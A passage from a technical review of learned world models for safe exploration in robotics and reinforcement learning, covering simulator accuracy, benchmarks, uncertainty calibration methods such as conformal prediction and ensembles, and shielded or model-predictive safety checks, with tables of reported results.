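A model that has learned these data correctly will still show a successful grasp in 83 per cent of its predictions and a miss in the other 17 per cent. The share of predicted misses rises to 50 per cent if 20 per cent of the grasps in the data are misses, and to 73 per cent if 40 per cent are. Robot datasets often consist of demonstrations in which an operator tries to complete the task, so failures are rare. An exploring agent fails more often than the operator, so a model trained on the operator's data will overestimate how often the agent succeeds.

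Duan and colleagues therefore made sure that about 20 per cent of the attempts in their training data for the AgiBot G2 were failed or clumsy. This may have reduced the bias but did not remove it. They give examples of false successes but do not report how often each model predicts one, which is the figure a designer of a safety check would most need.

The bias is probably strongest for serious accidents such as crushed hands, because a laboratory can't record hundreds of them as it can with missed grasps.

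### Ten minutes of stable video

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) report a much better result in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*. They trained the simulator from scratch on recordings of a two-armed robot, and it predicts stable video for more than ten minutes at 15 images per second on a single consumer graphics card.

Wang, Syed and colleagues measured accuracy over only 19.2 seconds, about 3 per cent of ten minutes, and support the ten-minute figure with sample videos. A video can remain stable even after its objects have ended up in the wrong places.

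The tasks were also narrow. The six real ones included pushing a T-shaped block, grasping a mug, routing a rope through clips and sweeping up a pile of small pieces. For each task, the researchers recorded about 600 episodes of 20 seconds, or 3.3 hours of data. They restricted the robot's movements in some tasks. In the block-pushing task, for example, the arms moved only in a plane. The images measured 128 by 128 pixels. Under these conditions, it is much easier to cover the possible situations well than in a kitchen or a hospital.

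Within these limits, the simulator was the most accurate of the five models compared. The table gives the results averaged over the six real tasks and one simulated task. The video distance compares the general look and motion of the predicted videos with those of real ones, and lower values are better in both columns:

| Model | Starting point | Mean squared pixel error | Video distance |
|---|---|---|---|
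| Interactive World Simulator | Trained from scratch | 0.005 | 243 |
| Dreamer 4 | Trained from scratch | 0.012 | 1,747 |
| Cosmos | Pretrained on video | 0.019 | 799 |
| UVA | Pretrained on images | 0.023 | 2,213 |
| DINO-WM | Pretrained image features, new dynamics model | 0.028 | 1,753 |

Dreamer 4 had a lower pixel error than Cosmos, but its video distance was more than twice as high, meaning its videos looked less natural overall. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on the measure. The Dreamer 4 result doesn't show what the original system could do, because it comes from a community reimplementation that used default settings and was trained on far less data than the original Minecraft model.

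The Interactive World Simulator was accurate enough to be useful for training policies. People controlled the simulated robot to produce demonstrations, which the policies learned to imitate. Diffusion Policy, a common imitation method, had an average task score of 87.9 per cent when trained on simulated demonstrations and 90.3 per cent when trained on real ones. The difference was larger for π0.5, a policy pretrained on data from many robots, which scored 73.1 and 88.8 per cent.

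Wang, Syed and colleagues also compared policies' scores in the simulator with their scores on the real robot. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.99 on four tasks, so the simulator can help developers choose between policies. But on three of the tasks, policies tended to score slightly higher in the simulator, which is consistent with the simulator being biased towards predicting success. The starting positions came from the range covered by the training data, and both the human operators and the trained policies were trying to complete the task. None of these tests measured how well the simulator predicts what happens when an agent tries something new.

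### Which measures identify a useful model?

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how to tell whether a video model is good enough to rely on. In its benchmark, WMBench, a robot policy acts inside a video model until the task ends. Human annotators compared the result with a real run and gave 3 points for the right outcome with realistic video, 2 for the right outcome with flawed video, 1 for the wrong outcome with realistic video, and 0 for the wrong outcome with flawed video. The video models came from more than 100 teams in a public competition.

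The researchers then calculated how strongly various automatic measures correlated with the annotators' scores:

| Automatic measure | Correlation with annotators' score |
|---|---|
| Objects keep their appearance | 0.88 |
| Perspective and depth look right | 0.86 |
| The video follows the instruction | 0.84 |
| Text descriptions of the real and predicted videos match | 0.11 |
| Contact and forces look right to a vision-language model | −0.11 |
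| Surface textures stay stable | −0.42 |
| The background stays stable | −0.45 |

The two most negative correlations arise because a model that ignores the actions and returns a frozen image has a perfectly stable background but is useless for judging a policy. More worrying for safety, the vision-language model's judgement of contact and forces did not help identify good models, so developers can't yet rely on such a judge to check whether a predicted collision is physically realistic.

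As a group, measures of visual fidelity had the highest correlation with the annotators' ratings (0.78), partly because the rating scale gives higher scores to realistic video. Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that staying faithful to the actions over a long rollout matters more than short-term realism. Their stronger evidence comes from 40-second rollouts, in which several models produced plausible video at first but then failed to keep the viewpoint or the objects' identities consistent.

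*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) likewise warns that measures of visual quality may not reflect how useful a model is for planning. Yang considers the best test to be how well an agent trained in the model performs in reality. This test comes too late for safe exploration, because the agent has to act in the real world before anyone knows the result.

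### Does pretraining help?

Pretraining on internet video could help a model predict events that the robot's own data lack, but the evidence so far is mixed.

In the comparison by Wang, Syed and colleagues, a small model trained from scratch beat Cosmos, a large pretrained video model that they had adapted to the same tasks. However, the small model was designed for these tasks, and the test included few situations outside its training data, where pretraining should matter most.

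The results in *WorldOracle* hint that models predict better when they are pretrained on a robot similar to the test robot. GE-Sim 2.0, the best model, had been pretrained on the AgiBot G1, an earlier robot similar to the G2. It led the next best model by about 20 points on the G2 but by only 7 on the YAM, a robot that looks and moves differently. On the YAM, Cosmos 3 predicted physical outcomes over whole episodes better than GE-Sim 2.0 did (62.9 versus 49.4). But similar pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the pretraining of DreamDojo and Cosmos 3 also included AgiBot robots, and they scored at least 20 points below GE-Sim 2.0 on the G2.

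When Ma and colleagues compared pretrained video models on six measures, larger models did not always score higher. Wan 2.2, with 5 billion parameters, averaged 0.595, while LTX 2.3, with 22 billion, averaged 0.578. Cosmos-Predict2.5, whose training data included robot and driving videos, had the highest average, 0.612.

Ma and colleagues also report that adding general videos of physical events to the robot data raised a model's average score from 0.565 to 0.614. But by far the largest gain was in the stability of surface textures, which they had found to correlate negatively with usefulness. The average of the other six measures fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.612, as did the accuracy of the arm's path, from 0.257 to 0.250. These figures do not support the claim that general physics videos made the model better at evaluating policies.

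None of the three studies trained the same video model with and without pretraining, so it is still unknown whether pretraining improves predictions of accidents that are missing from a robot's own data.

### Keeping long predictions on track

One remedy is to give the model a better memory. Many video models use only the last few images, so they can lose track of an object that the arm briefly hides. Ma and colleagues added a memory to Wan 2.1, a pretrained video model. The memory always keeps the first image of the episode, along with a selection of recent and older ones, so the model can refer back to how the scene first looked.

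They measured image accuracy in decibels, where an increase of 10 means a tenfold lower squared error. In the last 8 seconds of a 40-second rollout, accuracy was 17.4 decibels with the memory and 13.4 without it, so the memory made the squared error about 2.5 times lower. Even with the memory, accuracy was 2.4 decibels lower than in the first 8 seconds, and the distance between predicted and real videos had almost tripled.

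How the model receives the actions also makes a large difference. In another test with Wan 2.1, the score for the accuracy of the arm's path was 0.158 when the model received no actions. Supplying the actions as a separate list of numbers raised the score only to 0.162. Drawing the planned gripper positions as a map aligned with the pixels of the image raised it to 0.353. GE-Sim 2.0 uses similar maps, which may help explain why it followed the arm so well in *WorldOracle*. These maps show where the gripper will go, but not what will happen to the fruit.

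Training a model on its own rollouts can make it more robust to its own errors, as it did for models of walking robots. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to compressed camera images. During training, the model first predicts from a window of true images. Each prediction then replaces the oldest image in the window until the window contains only predictions. At every stage, the training compares the model's output with the true images.

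Tang and colleagues used the resulting model to improve a pretrained robot policy on LIBERO Long, a set of simulated multi-stage tasks. The policy succeeded in 71.2 per cent of trials, compared with 64.4 per cent for an earlier method that predicts full images on more powerful hardware. The two methods differ in several ways, so the training on rollouts may account for only part of the improvement.

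Tang and colleagues' method also avoids one form of model exploitation. A separate network estimates how close the robot is to finishing its task, but they use this estimate only to choose where practice rollouts start. They argue that if the estimate served as a reward, the policy could learn to exploit errors in the estimate instead of making progress.

Hierarchical prediction reduces the number of predictions in a long rollout. A coarse model might predict one second at a time, so it needs only ten predictions to look ten seconds ahead. The coarse model proposes intermediate goals, and a finer model plans the movements to reach the next one. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (Zhang, Terver et al., 2026) combined models at several time scales with MPC. On a real robot picking up and placing objects, this method succeeded in 70 per cent of trials, while planning with a single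 model never succeeded.

This is strong evidence that hierarchy can make long tasks possible. But a robot can complete a task without staying safe along the way. A coarse model that predicts the robot's position once a second may miss a collision between two predictions, so a safety check would also need the finer model.

### Language models as simulators

Language models learn to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. If the text is a log of an agent's actions and their results, the model learns to predict what an action will do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains this and notes that ordinary text may already teach a language model something about how the world works. Further training on logs of actions and results can make its predictions more accurate.

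*From Word to World* (2025) tested this with language models trained further on text environments. In a household game where the agent types commands to move objects between rooms, the models predicted the next state correctly over 99 per cent of the time. But if accuracy were exactly 99 per cent at each step and errors were independent, only about 61 per cent of 50-step rollouts would contain no mistake.

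On a shopping site, the predicted and real runs were consistent in only about 70 per cent of cases. This rose to nearly 100 per cent when the model started from real observations. The likely reason is that a language model can learn how a shopping site works but can't predict which products a particular search will return. Once it has the real results, it can more easily predict what the next clicks will do. An agent can therefore take harmless actions first, such as a search, and then use the model to predict the consequences of riskier ones, such as a purchase.

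That works only if the model correctly predicts what the risky action does. Yang points out that a simulated website can look the same as the real one while only approximating the processes behind it, such as payments. A predicted confirmation page is therefore weak evidence that a payment would go through. *From Word to World* finds that reliability depends on how complex the environment is and how well the training data cover the agent's behaviour.

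### Predicting step by step or all at once

An ordinary rollout is recursive, since each prediction starts from the last one. A direct model takes the whole sequence of actions and predicts only the final result. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares these two approaches with a third, called structured reasoning. In a single pass, the structured reasoning model lists what each action changes. Ordinary software then applies those changes to a written description of the starting state and leaves all other facts as they were.

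They used three text environments: ScienceWorld, in which an agent carries out simple science experiments; Jericho, a collection of text adventures; and CEO-Bench, a simulated company. All the trained models started from the same language model. Each one predicted the same final observation from different distances, so a change in the score reflects the length of the prediction and not a harder target. The table gives the accuracy in two of the environments, where 100 is perfect:

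| Method | ScienceWorld, 1 step | ScienceWorld, 10 steps | CEO-Bench, 1 step | CEO-Bench, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 94.5 | 73.7 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Direct | 97.0 | 79.6 | 89.0 | 74.8 |
| Structured reasoning | 96.4 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 81.7 |

High accuracy at one step can be weak evidence that a model predicts well. On CEO-Bench, copying the last observation scored 90.1, better than the direct model, because a company changes little in one step. After ten steps, copying scored 59.2.

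Recursive prediction beat direct prediction on CEO-Bench for up to five steps and on Jericho for short horizons. When predicting Jericho's game score, it had an average error of 0.2 points after one step, compared with 1.3 for structured reasoning. After 20 steps, its error was 4.7 points, compared with 2.2 for structured reasoning. A safety check that uses predictions only one or two steps ahead may therefore work better with a recursive model.

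Structured reasoning also benefited from extra training, so the table overstates the effect of avoiding recursion. It led the ordinary recursive model by an average of 6.3 points on CEO-Bench, but the lead fell to 3.1 points when Wang, Gao and colleagues trained a recursive model in the same way, without the last two additions to their method.

In another experiment, the researchers tested directly how a mistake spreads. They added a false fact to the company's description, an unexplained loss of $5,000 a week, and had the models predict up to ten steps ahead. Accuracy fell by an average of 11.1 points for the recursive model but only 1.7 for structured reasoning. A false fact that didn't concern the predicted quantities had almost no effect on either.

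The last experiment is the most relevant to safe exploration. The simulated company followed one of three plans, such as rapid growth or cost cutting, from the same starting point. Each model received the actions of one plan, and the researchers checked whether its prediction was closer to that plan's result than to the others, after correcting for how similar the results were. Only structured reasoning passed, by a small margin. The ordinary recursive and direct models did worse than a forecast that ignored the plan, even though their general accuracy was reasonable. Such a model might forecast the company's cash fairly well while wrongly predicting which plan would bankrupt it.

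## Can a model tell when its predictions are unreliable?

An agent can use an inaccurate model safely if the model gives a realistic estimate of its error. Suppose a reactor has a limit of 200 °C, and a model predicts that an action will heat it to 190 °C when the true result would be 205 °C. If the model gives an error range of plus or minus 20 degrees, the agent avoids the action, but if the range is plus or minus 2 degrees, the agent goes ahead and breaches the limit. Wang and colleagues also warn against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone.

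Error ranges have to be calibrated, so that a 90 per cent range contains the true value 90 per cent of the time, and narrow enough to be useful. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019), an early argument for calibrated world models, points out that a calibrated model can still be useless, for example if it gives every action the same average risk.

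The source of the uncertainty also matters. It can be epistemic, as with a valve that the agent has never opened, or come from randomness, as with the throw of a die. An agent that mistakes randomness for epistemic uncertainty wastes time exploring states where it can't learn anything. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may treat an unknown danger as ordinary noise.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function *f* from measurements *y* at known points. It relies on a kernel k(x, x′), which specifies how closely related the function's values at two points should be. The prediction μ and its variance σ² at a new point *x* are:

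μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + νI)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + νI)⁻¹k(x)

*K* holds the kernel values for all pairs of measured points, and the vector k(x) holds those between *x* and each measured point. ν is the noise variance, and *I* is the identity matrix. The variance is k(x, x) before any measurements and shrinks near measured points. For a fixed kernel, it depends only on where the measurements are, because *y* does not appear in the second formula. If the real system changes more abruptly than the kernel assumes, σ does not reflect the additional error.

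To turn σ into a safety guarantee, the agent needs a multiplier β for which |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x) at every point and every time, with probability at least 1 − δ. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give this formula:

β = B + (R/√ν)·√(2·ln(det(I + K/ν)/δ))

*R* limits the size of the noise. *B* is an upper limit on the function's norm, which roughly measures how large and wiggly the function is, relative to the kernel. Most software sets β to a fixed number instead of using the formula. For example, Koller and colleagues used two standard deviations on cart-pole.

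Fiedler and colleagues tested the consequences with SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes settings by trial and tries only those it predicts to be safe. Their test function had a single input, which makes this an easy case:

| How β was set | Runs with a safety violation, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula, with *B* a quarter of its true value | 1,338 |
| Formula, with the true *B* | 0 |

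The formula works only if *B* is known. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive *B* from what they know about a system. Choosing a very large *B* to be cautious can make the error ranges so wide that exploration stops. They propose relying instead on a Lipschitz constant, which engineers can sometimes derive from physics. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates *B* from data and guarantees that, with high probability, the estimate is high enough.

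Gaussian processes also require a lot of computation. In the standard version, ten times as many measurements require about a thousand times as much computation, and systems with many variables usually need far more measurements.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Developers of larger models often train several neural networks on the same task from different random starting values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common formula for the disagreement among *M* networks:

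u(s, a) = (1/M) Σₘ ‖f̂ₘ(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

Here μ is the networks' average prediction. Where there is plenty of data, all the networks are trained to fit it, so they agree. Elsewhere, their predictions can differ. Training and running *M* networks takes about *M* times as much computation as using a single network. For models that compress camera images, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) explains that training a full ensemble is also unstable, because each model's compressed representation keeps changing during training. The paper uses a small separate ensemble instead.

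As with Dyna-SAuR, the networks can agree on a wrong prediction, such as normal grip on ice if the recordings contain no icy floors.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how well disagreement among five models indicated their prediction error. The correlation was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy performing the task, but only 0.027 when they were random. Disagreement was therefore a useful sign of error near the training data, but an exploring agent has to go beyond that data.

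### Recalibration after training

Recalibration uses held-out data to correct a model's stated probabilities. For each held-out transition, developers look up F(s′), the probability that the model gave to a value no higher than the observed one. They then calculate:

R(p) = share of held-out transitions with F(s′) ≤ p

R(p) is the fraction of cases in which the true value fell at or below the model's p quantile, so a calibrated model has R(p) = p. If R(0.95) is only 0.85, the true value exceeded the model's 95 per cent quantile in 15 per cent of cases instead of 5. Replacing the model's cumulative distribution *F* with R(F) moves that quantile outwards.

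Recalibrating a model's uncertainty estimates requires held-out data but little computation. When Malik and colleagues added recalibration to an existing ensemble method on HalfCheetah, the agent needed half as many real steps as the previous best method.

But the correction holds only on average over the held-out data, so ranges that are too wide in routine states can offset ranges that are too narrow near a safety limit. Malik and colleagues also corrected each state variable separately, because recalibrating the joint distribution of many dependent variables is computationally intractable without approximations.

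Their method recalibrates only one-step predictions. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) cites the same one-step recalibration for neural networks, although its theory requires the model to be calibrated throughout learning. The safety proof by Wendl and colleagues relies on a similar assumption.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction derives an error range from past errors and works with any model. Suppose developers compare nine predictions of a reactor's temperature with held-out measurements. The sizes of the errors, in degrees, are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0. If the next error arises under the same conditions, it and the nine past errors are all equally likely to be the largest. The next error therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding 2.0, so a range of plus or minus 2 degrees around the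 prediction has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true temperature.

A range set by the *k*th smallest of *n* held-out errors has a coverage of k/(n + 1), so a 99 per cent range requires at least 99 errors. This guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that the old and new cases could equally well have occurred in any order. Exploration violates this condition because the agent moves into new states as it learns.

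Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the range while the system is running. Let α be the target share of misses, αₜ the share used to set the range at time *t*, and errₜ equal to 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The update is:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + κ(α − errₜ)

With α = 0.1 and their step size of κ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ from 0.1 to 0.0955, which widens the next range, while a correct prediction raises it from 0.1 to 0.1005. Nine correct predictions offset one miss, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10 per cent.

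This holds however the environment changes, provided that the range becomes infinitely wide whenever αₜ falls below zero. A shield would then have to reject every action. After *T* steps, the average miss rate differs from α by at most:

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + κ)/(κT)

Starting from α₁ = 0.1, this equals 181/T, so it takes 18,100 steps to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of the target. That is six minutes for a robot controlled 50 times per second, but four months in the glucose task. A larger κ shortens the wait but makes the width of the range fluctuate more.

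*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the ordinary one because it applies only on average over the data stream. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, 50 of them near a safety limit. A 90 per cent target allows the model to be wrong at 100 steps, so it could be wrong at all 50 steps near the limit and still meet the target.

The update rule can make this more likely. A long series of correct predictions in routine states narrows the range just before the agent approaches the limit. The range widens again only after an outcome falls outside it, and that outcome may be the accident. Developers could calibrate separately for states near the limit, but for a 99 per cent range they would need at least 99 prediction errors from states that a cautious agent avoids.

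In tests on stock-market volatility, Gibbs and Candès kept coverage near 90 per cent, even through the 2008 financial crisis. However, they averaged coverage over 500 trading days, so a week of very poor coverage could go unnoticed. SafeCARL's conformal margin worked on cart-pole, but only for one-step predictions.

### Why calibrated steps don't make calibrated rollouts

Suppose a model's one-step errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the model reports this correctly. If the errors simply add up and any two have a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation after *n* steps is:

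0.01·√(n(1 + (n − 1)r))

After 100 steps, this is 0.1 if the errors are independent, 0.33 if *r* is just 0.1, and 1 if the same error recurs at every step. Assuming independence may therefore make the predicted range three to ten times too narrow, even though each step is calibrated. Such correlations are common. For example, a model that underestimates friction does so at every step.

Shahid and Fleming (2025), in *HopCast*, compared ways of carrying uncertainty through a rollout. They used five simulated systems without actions, such as populations of predators and prey. For nine ranges, from 10 to 90 per cent, they compared the stated coverage with the actual coverage and added up the squared differences. The last column converts their average result into a typical gap:

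| Method | What it feeds into the next step | Calibration error | Typical gap in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopCast | A single prediction, with the error range learned separately | 0.046 | 7 points |
| Trajectory sampling | A random draw from the predicted distribution, kept separate for each trajectory | 0.075 | 9 points |
| Expectation | The predicted average | 0.21 | 15 points |
| Moment matching | Draws from one bell curve fitted to all the networks' predictions | 0.68 | 27 points |

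Adding networks to an ensemble widened its ranges only up to a point, so a larger ensemble did not always correct overconfidence. HopCast learns which errors tend to follow from similar starting points, predicted states and times. It therefore needs recorded trajectories at least as long as the rollouts it assesses.

Gaussian processes have a similar problem. According to *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues, 2024), most practical methods for multi-step prediction either give overly cautious ranges or undermine the safety guarantee. The paper instead samples several functions that fit the data and simulates a trajectory with each, as does *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025). Because each trajectory uses one function throughout, an error such as underestimated friction persists from step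 to step, as it would in reality.

Planning can break calibration even if every rollout has a correct error range. If 100 plans are equally risky and the errors in their predicted risk are independent and normally distributed, a 95 per cent range contains the true risk of a randomly picked plan 95 per cent of the time. But the plan with the lowest predicted risk has the most optimistic error, and its range contains the true risk only about 8 per cent of the time. The effect is usually smaller in practice because real plans differ in quality and share some errors. This is one way model exploitation arises, so developers also have to test calibration on the plans the agent chooses.

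### Measured calibration on a walking robot

A later extension of *Robotic World Model* uses an ensemble of five predictors and lowers the reward the agent expects when they disagree. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested the released version on ten 20-second recordings of the same robot, ANYmal D.

The disagreement identified the worse predictions very well. Over 100 steps, or two seconds, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ranking. But it greatly understated the size of the errors. In a calibrated model with normally distributed errors, the true value falls within one standard deviation 68 per cent of the time. Here it did so only 16 per cent of the time at one step and 4.6 per cent over 100 steps. Correcting this would require multiplying the spread by 6.6 at one step, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368.

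Singh identified several causes. Each predictor shares 89 per cent of its parameters with the others, so they have many of the same blind spots. The software also feeds their average prediction back to all five after every step, which prevents their trajectories from drifting apart as errors accumulate. Letting each predictor continue from its own predictions helped considerably:

| Ensemble | Each predictor continues from | Coverage over 100 steps (target 68%) |
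|---|---|---|
| Released model | The average prediction | 4.6% |
| Released model | Its own prediction | 33% |
| Singh's models, five predictors with shared parameters | Their own predictions | 42% |
| Singh's models, three trained independently | Their own predictions | 48% |

Singh tested the last two ensembles on recordings they had not trained on. The released model may have trained on its test recordings, and in Singh's other tests, testing a model on its training recordings made long-range calibration look better. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), a companion study, found that five independently trained models were twice as well calibrated as the shared version over 100 steps, but still far too confident.

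The predictors also estimate the randomness of the environment, but a flaw in the training objective makes that estimate useless. For a predicted average μ, a predicted standard deviation σ and a true value *y*, the average loss is:

(μ − y)² + σ²

This is lowest at σ = 0, so training pushes the estimated randomness towards zero however noisy the environment is.

Singh also tried multiplying the spread by a different factor for each horizon. On the released model, this brought coverage within one standard deviation close to its target. But coverage within two standard deviations was 84 per cent over 100 steps instead of 95, so large errors were still more common than predicted. The correction worked in only 72 of 180 tests on recordings that Singh's own models had not been trained on.

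A good ranking can be enough for an agent that only needs to prefer familiar plans to unfamiliar ones. A shield also needs the size of the error to determine whether the robot will stay within its limits. Singh tested only one robot, walking on flat ground. He did not train a policy, so the results don't include the effect of a planner favouring optimistic errors.

### Do video models predict the right spread of outcomes?

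A video model can represent uncertainty by producing different videos from the same starting image. If a robot drops a glass in one out of ten attempts, about one in ten predicted videos should show it falling. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz et al., 2026) tested whether six video models get such proportions right. The researchers all work at Odyssey, which makes world models and so has a commercial interest in how people judge them, but the models they tested came from other developers.

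They chose nine scenes with known probabilities, such as the throw of a die, and had each model produce 32 videos per scene. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, identified the outcomes and agreed with human annotators on 94 per cent of a sample. The score is the share of probability that a model assigns to the wrong outcomes, so 0 is perfect. The table leaves out models with three or fewer usable videos of a scene:

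| Scene | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Person turns left or right | 0.02 (Cosmos3-Super) | 0.50 (Veo 3.1) |
| Ball falls through an animated board of pegs into one of 11 bins | 0.20 (Runway Gen-4.5) | 0.75 (WAN-2.7) |
| Throw of a die | 0.28 (Cosmos3-Super) | 0.83 (Veo 3.1) |
| Draw of one of 20 lottery balls | 0.40 (SeeDance-2.0) | 0.95 (HappyHorse-1.0) |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because chance alone produces higher scores when there are more possible outcomes. With 32 throws of a die, even a perfect model would score about 0.16 on average.

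Of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough usable videos, 28 were significantly miscalibrated. The most common error was producing a few outcomes far too often. For example, Veo 3.1 showed the same face of the die in all 32 videos. The other 16 combinations may also be miscalibrated, because 32 videos are enough to reliably detect only large deviations.

*Introducing CaliBench* (Sadeghi, 2026) warns that a simulator that always shows the most likely outcome will hide rare dangerous events. One remedy is to weaken the guidance setting, which controls how closely a video follows its prompt. In the one model where this was possible, outcomes became more varied, but fewer videos were usable.

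*CaliBench* tests only whether models reproduce known randomness, not whether they can detect unfamiliar situations. None of its scenes involves a robot's actions. Checking for rare accidents would also take far more videos. If an action causes an accident once in 1,000 attempts, even a perfectly calibrated model would need to generate about 3,000 videos to have a 95 per cent chance of showing at least one accident.

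## How safe has exploration been when a learned model guided it?

The most direct evidence on safe exploration is the failures that happen during training, since an agent may crash many times before it learns a safe policy. RL-AR had no failures in early training, but it planned with known equations for the dynamics. For agents that learned the dynamics, how safe they appear depends heavily on what the researchers counted as a violation.

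In Safety Gym, a simulated robot has to reach a goal without entering hazard zones or bumping into vases. Each step on which it does either usually adds 1 to a safety cost, and researchers commonly allow an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Over 5 million steps of training, an agent could accumulate a cost of 125,000 without exceeding this limit. On cart-pole, by contrast, Koller and colleagues counted a single fall as a failure.

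Averages can also hide rare disasters. If researchers estimate the average cost from ten episodes, they have a 90 per cent chance of missing a disaster that happens in one episode in a hundred. Some results also leave out any violations that happen while the agent collects its first data.

### Predicting only as far as the way back

The main way to avoid long-horizon error is to predict only far enough ahead to be sure the agent can return to a safe state. Koller and colleagues did this with two-step plans on cart-pole, and Goodall's shield uses the same principle.

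Short predictions can protect an agent throughout a long episode. The agent takes a new action only after using the model to confirm a way back, so it can always fall back on the last confirmed plan. A 1,000-step episode therefore requires 1,000 short predictions instead of one long one.

Predicting fewer steps ahead can greatly reduce the effect of model error. With a one-step error of 0.01 and L = 1.1, the worst-case error is 11.6 after 50 steps but 0.06 after five.

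Early methods of this kind were hard to scale. Wendl and colleagues describe a 2017 method that divided the state space into a grid to work out which states were safe, and relied on manual resets at every time step. With 100 divisions per variable, such a grid has 100 million cells for four variables and 10⁴⁸ for 24.

In 2025, Manish Prajapat and others used MPC to avoid computing the safe states explicitly while ensuring that the agent could always return to a safe state. A planner has to check only the states along each plan, so the computation doesn't multiply with every added variable. But the planner has to solve an optimisation problem before each action. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier MPC methods, including that of Koller and colleagues, as needing a lot of computation to run in real time.

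The agent also needs a safe region and a backup controller before it starts, and engineers often derive both from known equations. Ensemble predictive safety certification, a technique from 2024, needs only recorded data from a safe controller in advance. It uses an ensemble of neural networks as the model in tube-based MPC and corrects the learner's actions when they could lead to a violation. It led to significantly fewer violations than similar learning methods, but it does not rule them out. A safe controller rarely visits dangerous states, so its recordings contain little information about them.

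A fallback controller can also take over when the model faces a situation unlike its training data. In *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2025), a self-driving car uses an ensemble to predict where pedestrians will walk. If a monitor flags the predictions as unreliable, the car switches to a controller based on reachability analysis, which considers every state that could follow instead of one forecast. The switch protects pedestrians only if it happens while the car can still avoid them.

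### When there is no way back

The required horizon depends on how long the return takes. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs five seconds to stop, or 300 steps for a controller running 60 times per second. At 3 metres per second it needs only 30 steps. An agent can therefore make its predictions easier by driving slowly, but it learns little about driving fast.

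Some actions can't be undone, such as giving a patient insulin or making a robot jump. The agent may still be able to limit the damage, for example by giving glucagon or preparing for the landing, but the model then has to predict the whole process until the danger has passed, which takes a fraction of a second for a robot's landing but may take hours for insulin.

The safety check can also miss delayed harm, such as an insulin overdose that lowers blood glucose only after the plan ends. If the safe region depends only on glucose, the check approves the dose. To prevent this, the safe region would also have to account for the insulin still active in the body. But in the two-hormone glucose task, 11 of the 12 internal variables are hidden from the agent, so it can't check them directly.

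A strict return rule may also block useful exploration. If the model's predictions are too uncertain to confirm a way back from a state, the agent never visits that state, even if it is harmless. More data from nearby states can help, but not if the agent can only learn about the return by attempting it.

VELM, another method from 2024, checks the whole task instead. It learns the dynamics as symbolic equations, such as a formula for how speed depends on force and friction, and uses them to verify that the agent stays within its limits throughout. This can catch harm late in the task that a shorter check would miss. But the verification applies to the learned equations, not to the real system. If the equations leave out an icy patch of floor, the agent can crash despite a valid proof that it will stop in time. VELM also still has the long-horizon problem, because errors in the equations have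 more time to grow during a longer task.

### Learning from camera images

The methods above mostly suit systems with a manageable number of variables. For robots that learn from camera images, researchers have instead used pessimistic estimates of the total cost of an episode.

As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, presented an agent called CERL. It learns several world models from images and predicts a policy's safety cost with each of them. It then assumes that the highest of these predictions is correct and looks for a policy π that maximises:

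predicted reward(π) + η·log(*d* − highest predicted cost(π))

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the predicted cost approaches the budget *d*, which keeps the policy away from the limit. The number η sets the weight of this term.

Researchers tested CERL on three Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles, using a cost budget of 25 per episode and five random seeds. Of the three methods tested, only CERL stayed within the budget throughout training. LAMBDA (an earlier agent that also learned a world model) and Constrained Policy Optimization both needed roughly 1.5 million steps, or 1,500 episodes, to meet it. The researchers estimated costs from ten episodes at a time, so the result concerns average cost and provides little evidence about rare, severe accidents.

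It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the world models. LAMBDA plans with similar models but enforces the constraint differently, and As, Krause and Sukhija believe that CERL's log-barrier optimiser was crucial. They acknowledge that its theoretical assumptions are hard to meet in practice, so CERL has no practical safety guarantee. CERL also limits only the expected cost, so individual violations can still occur.

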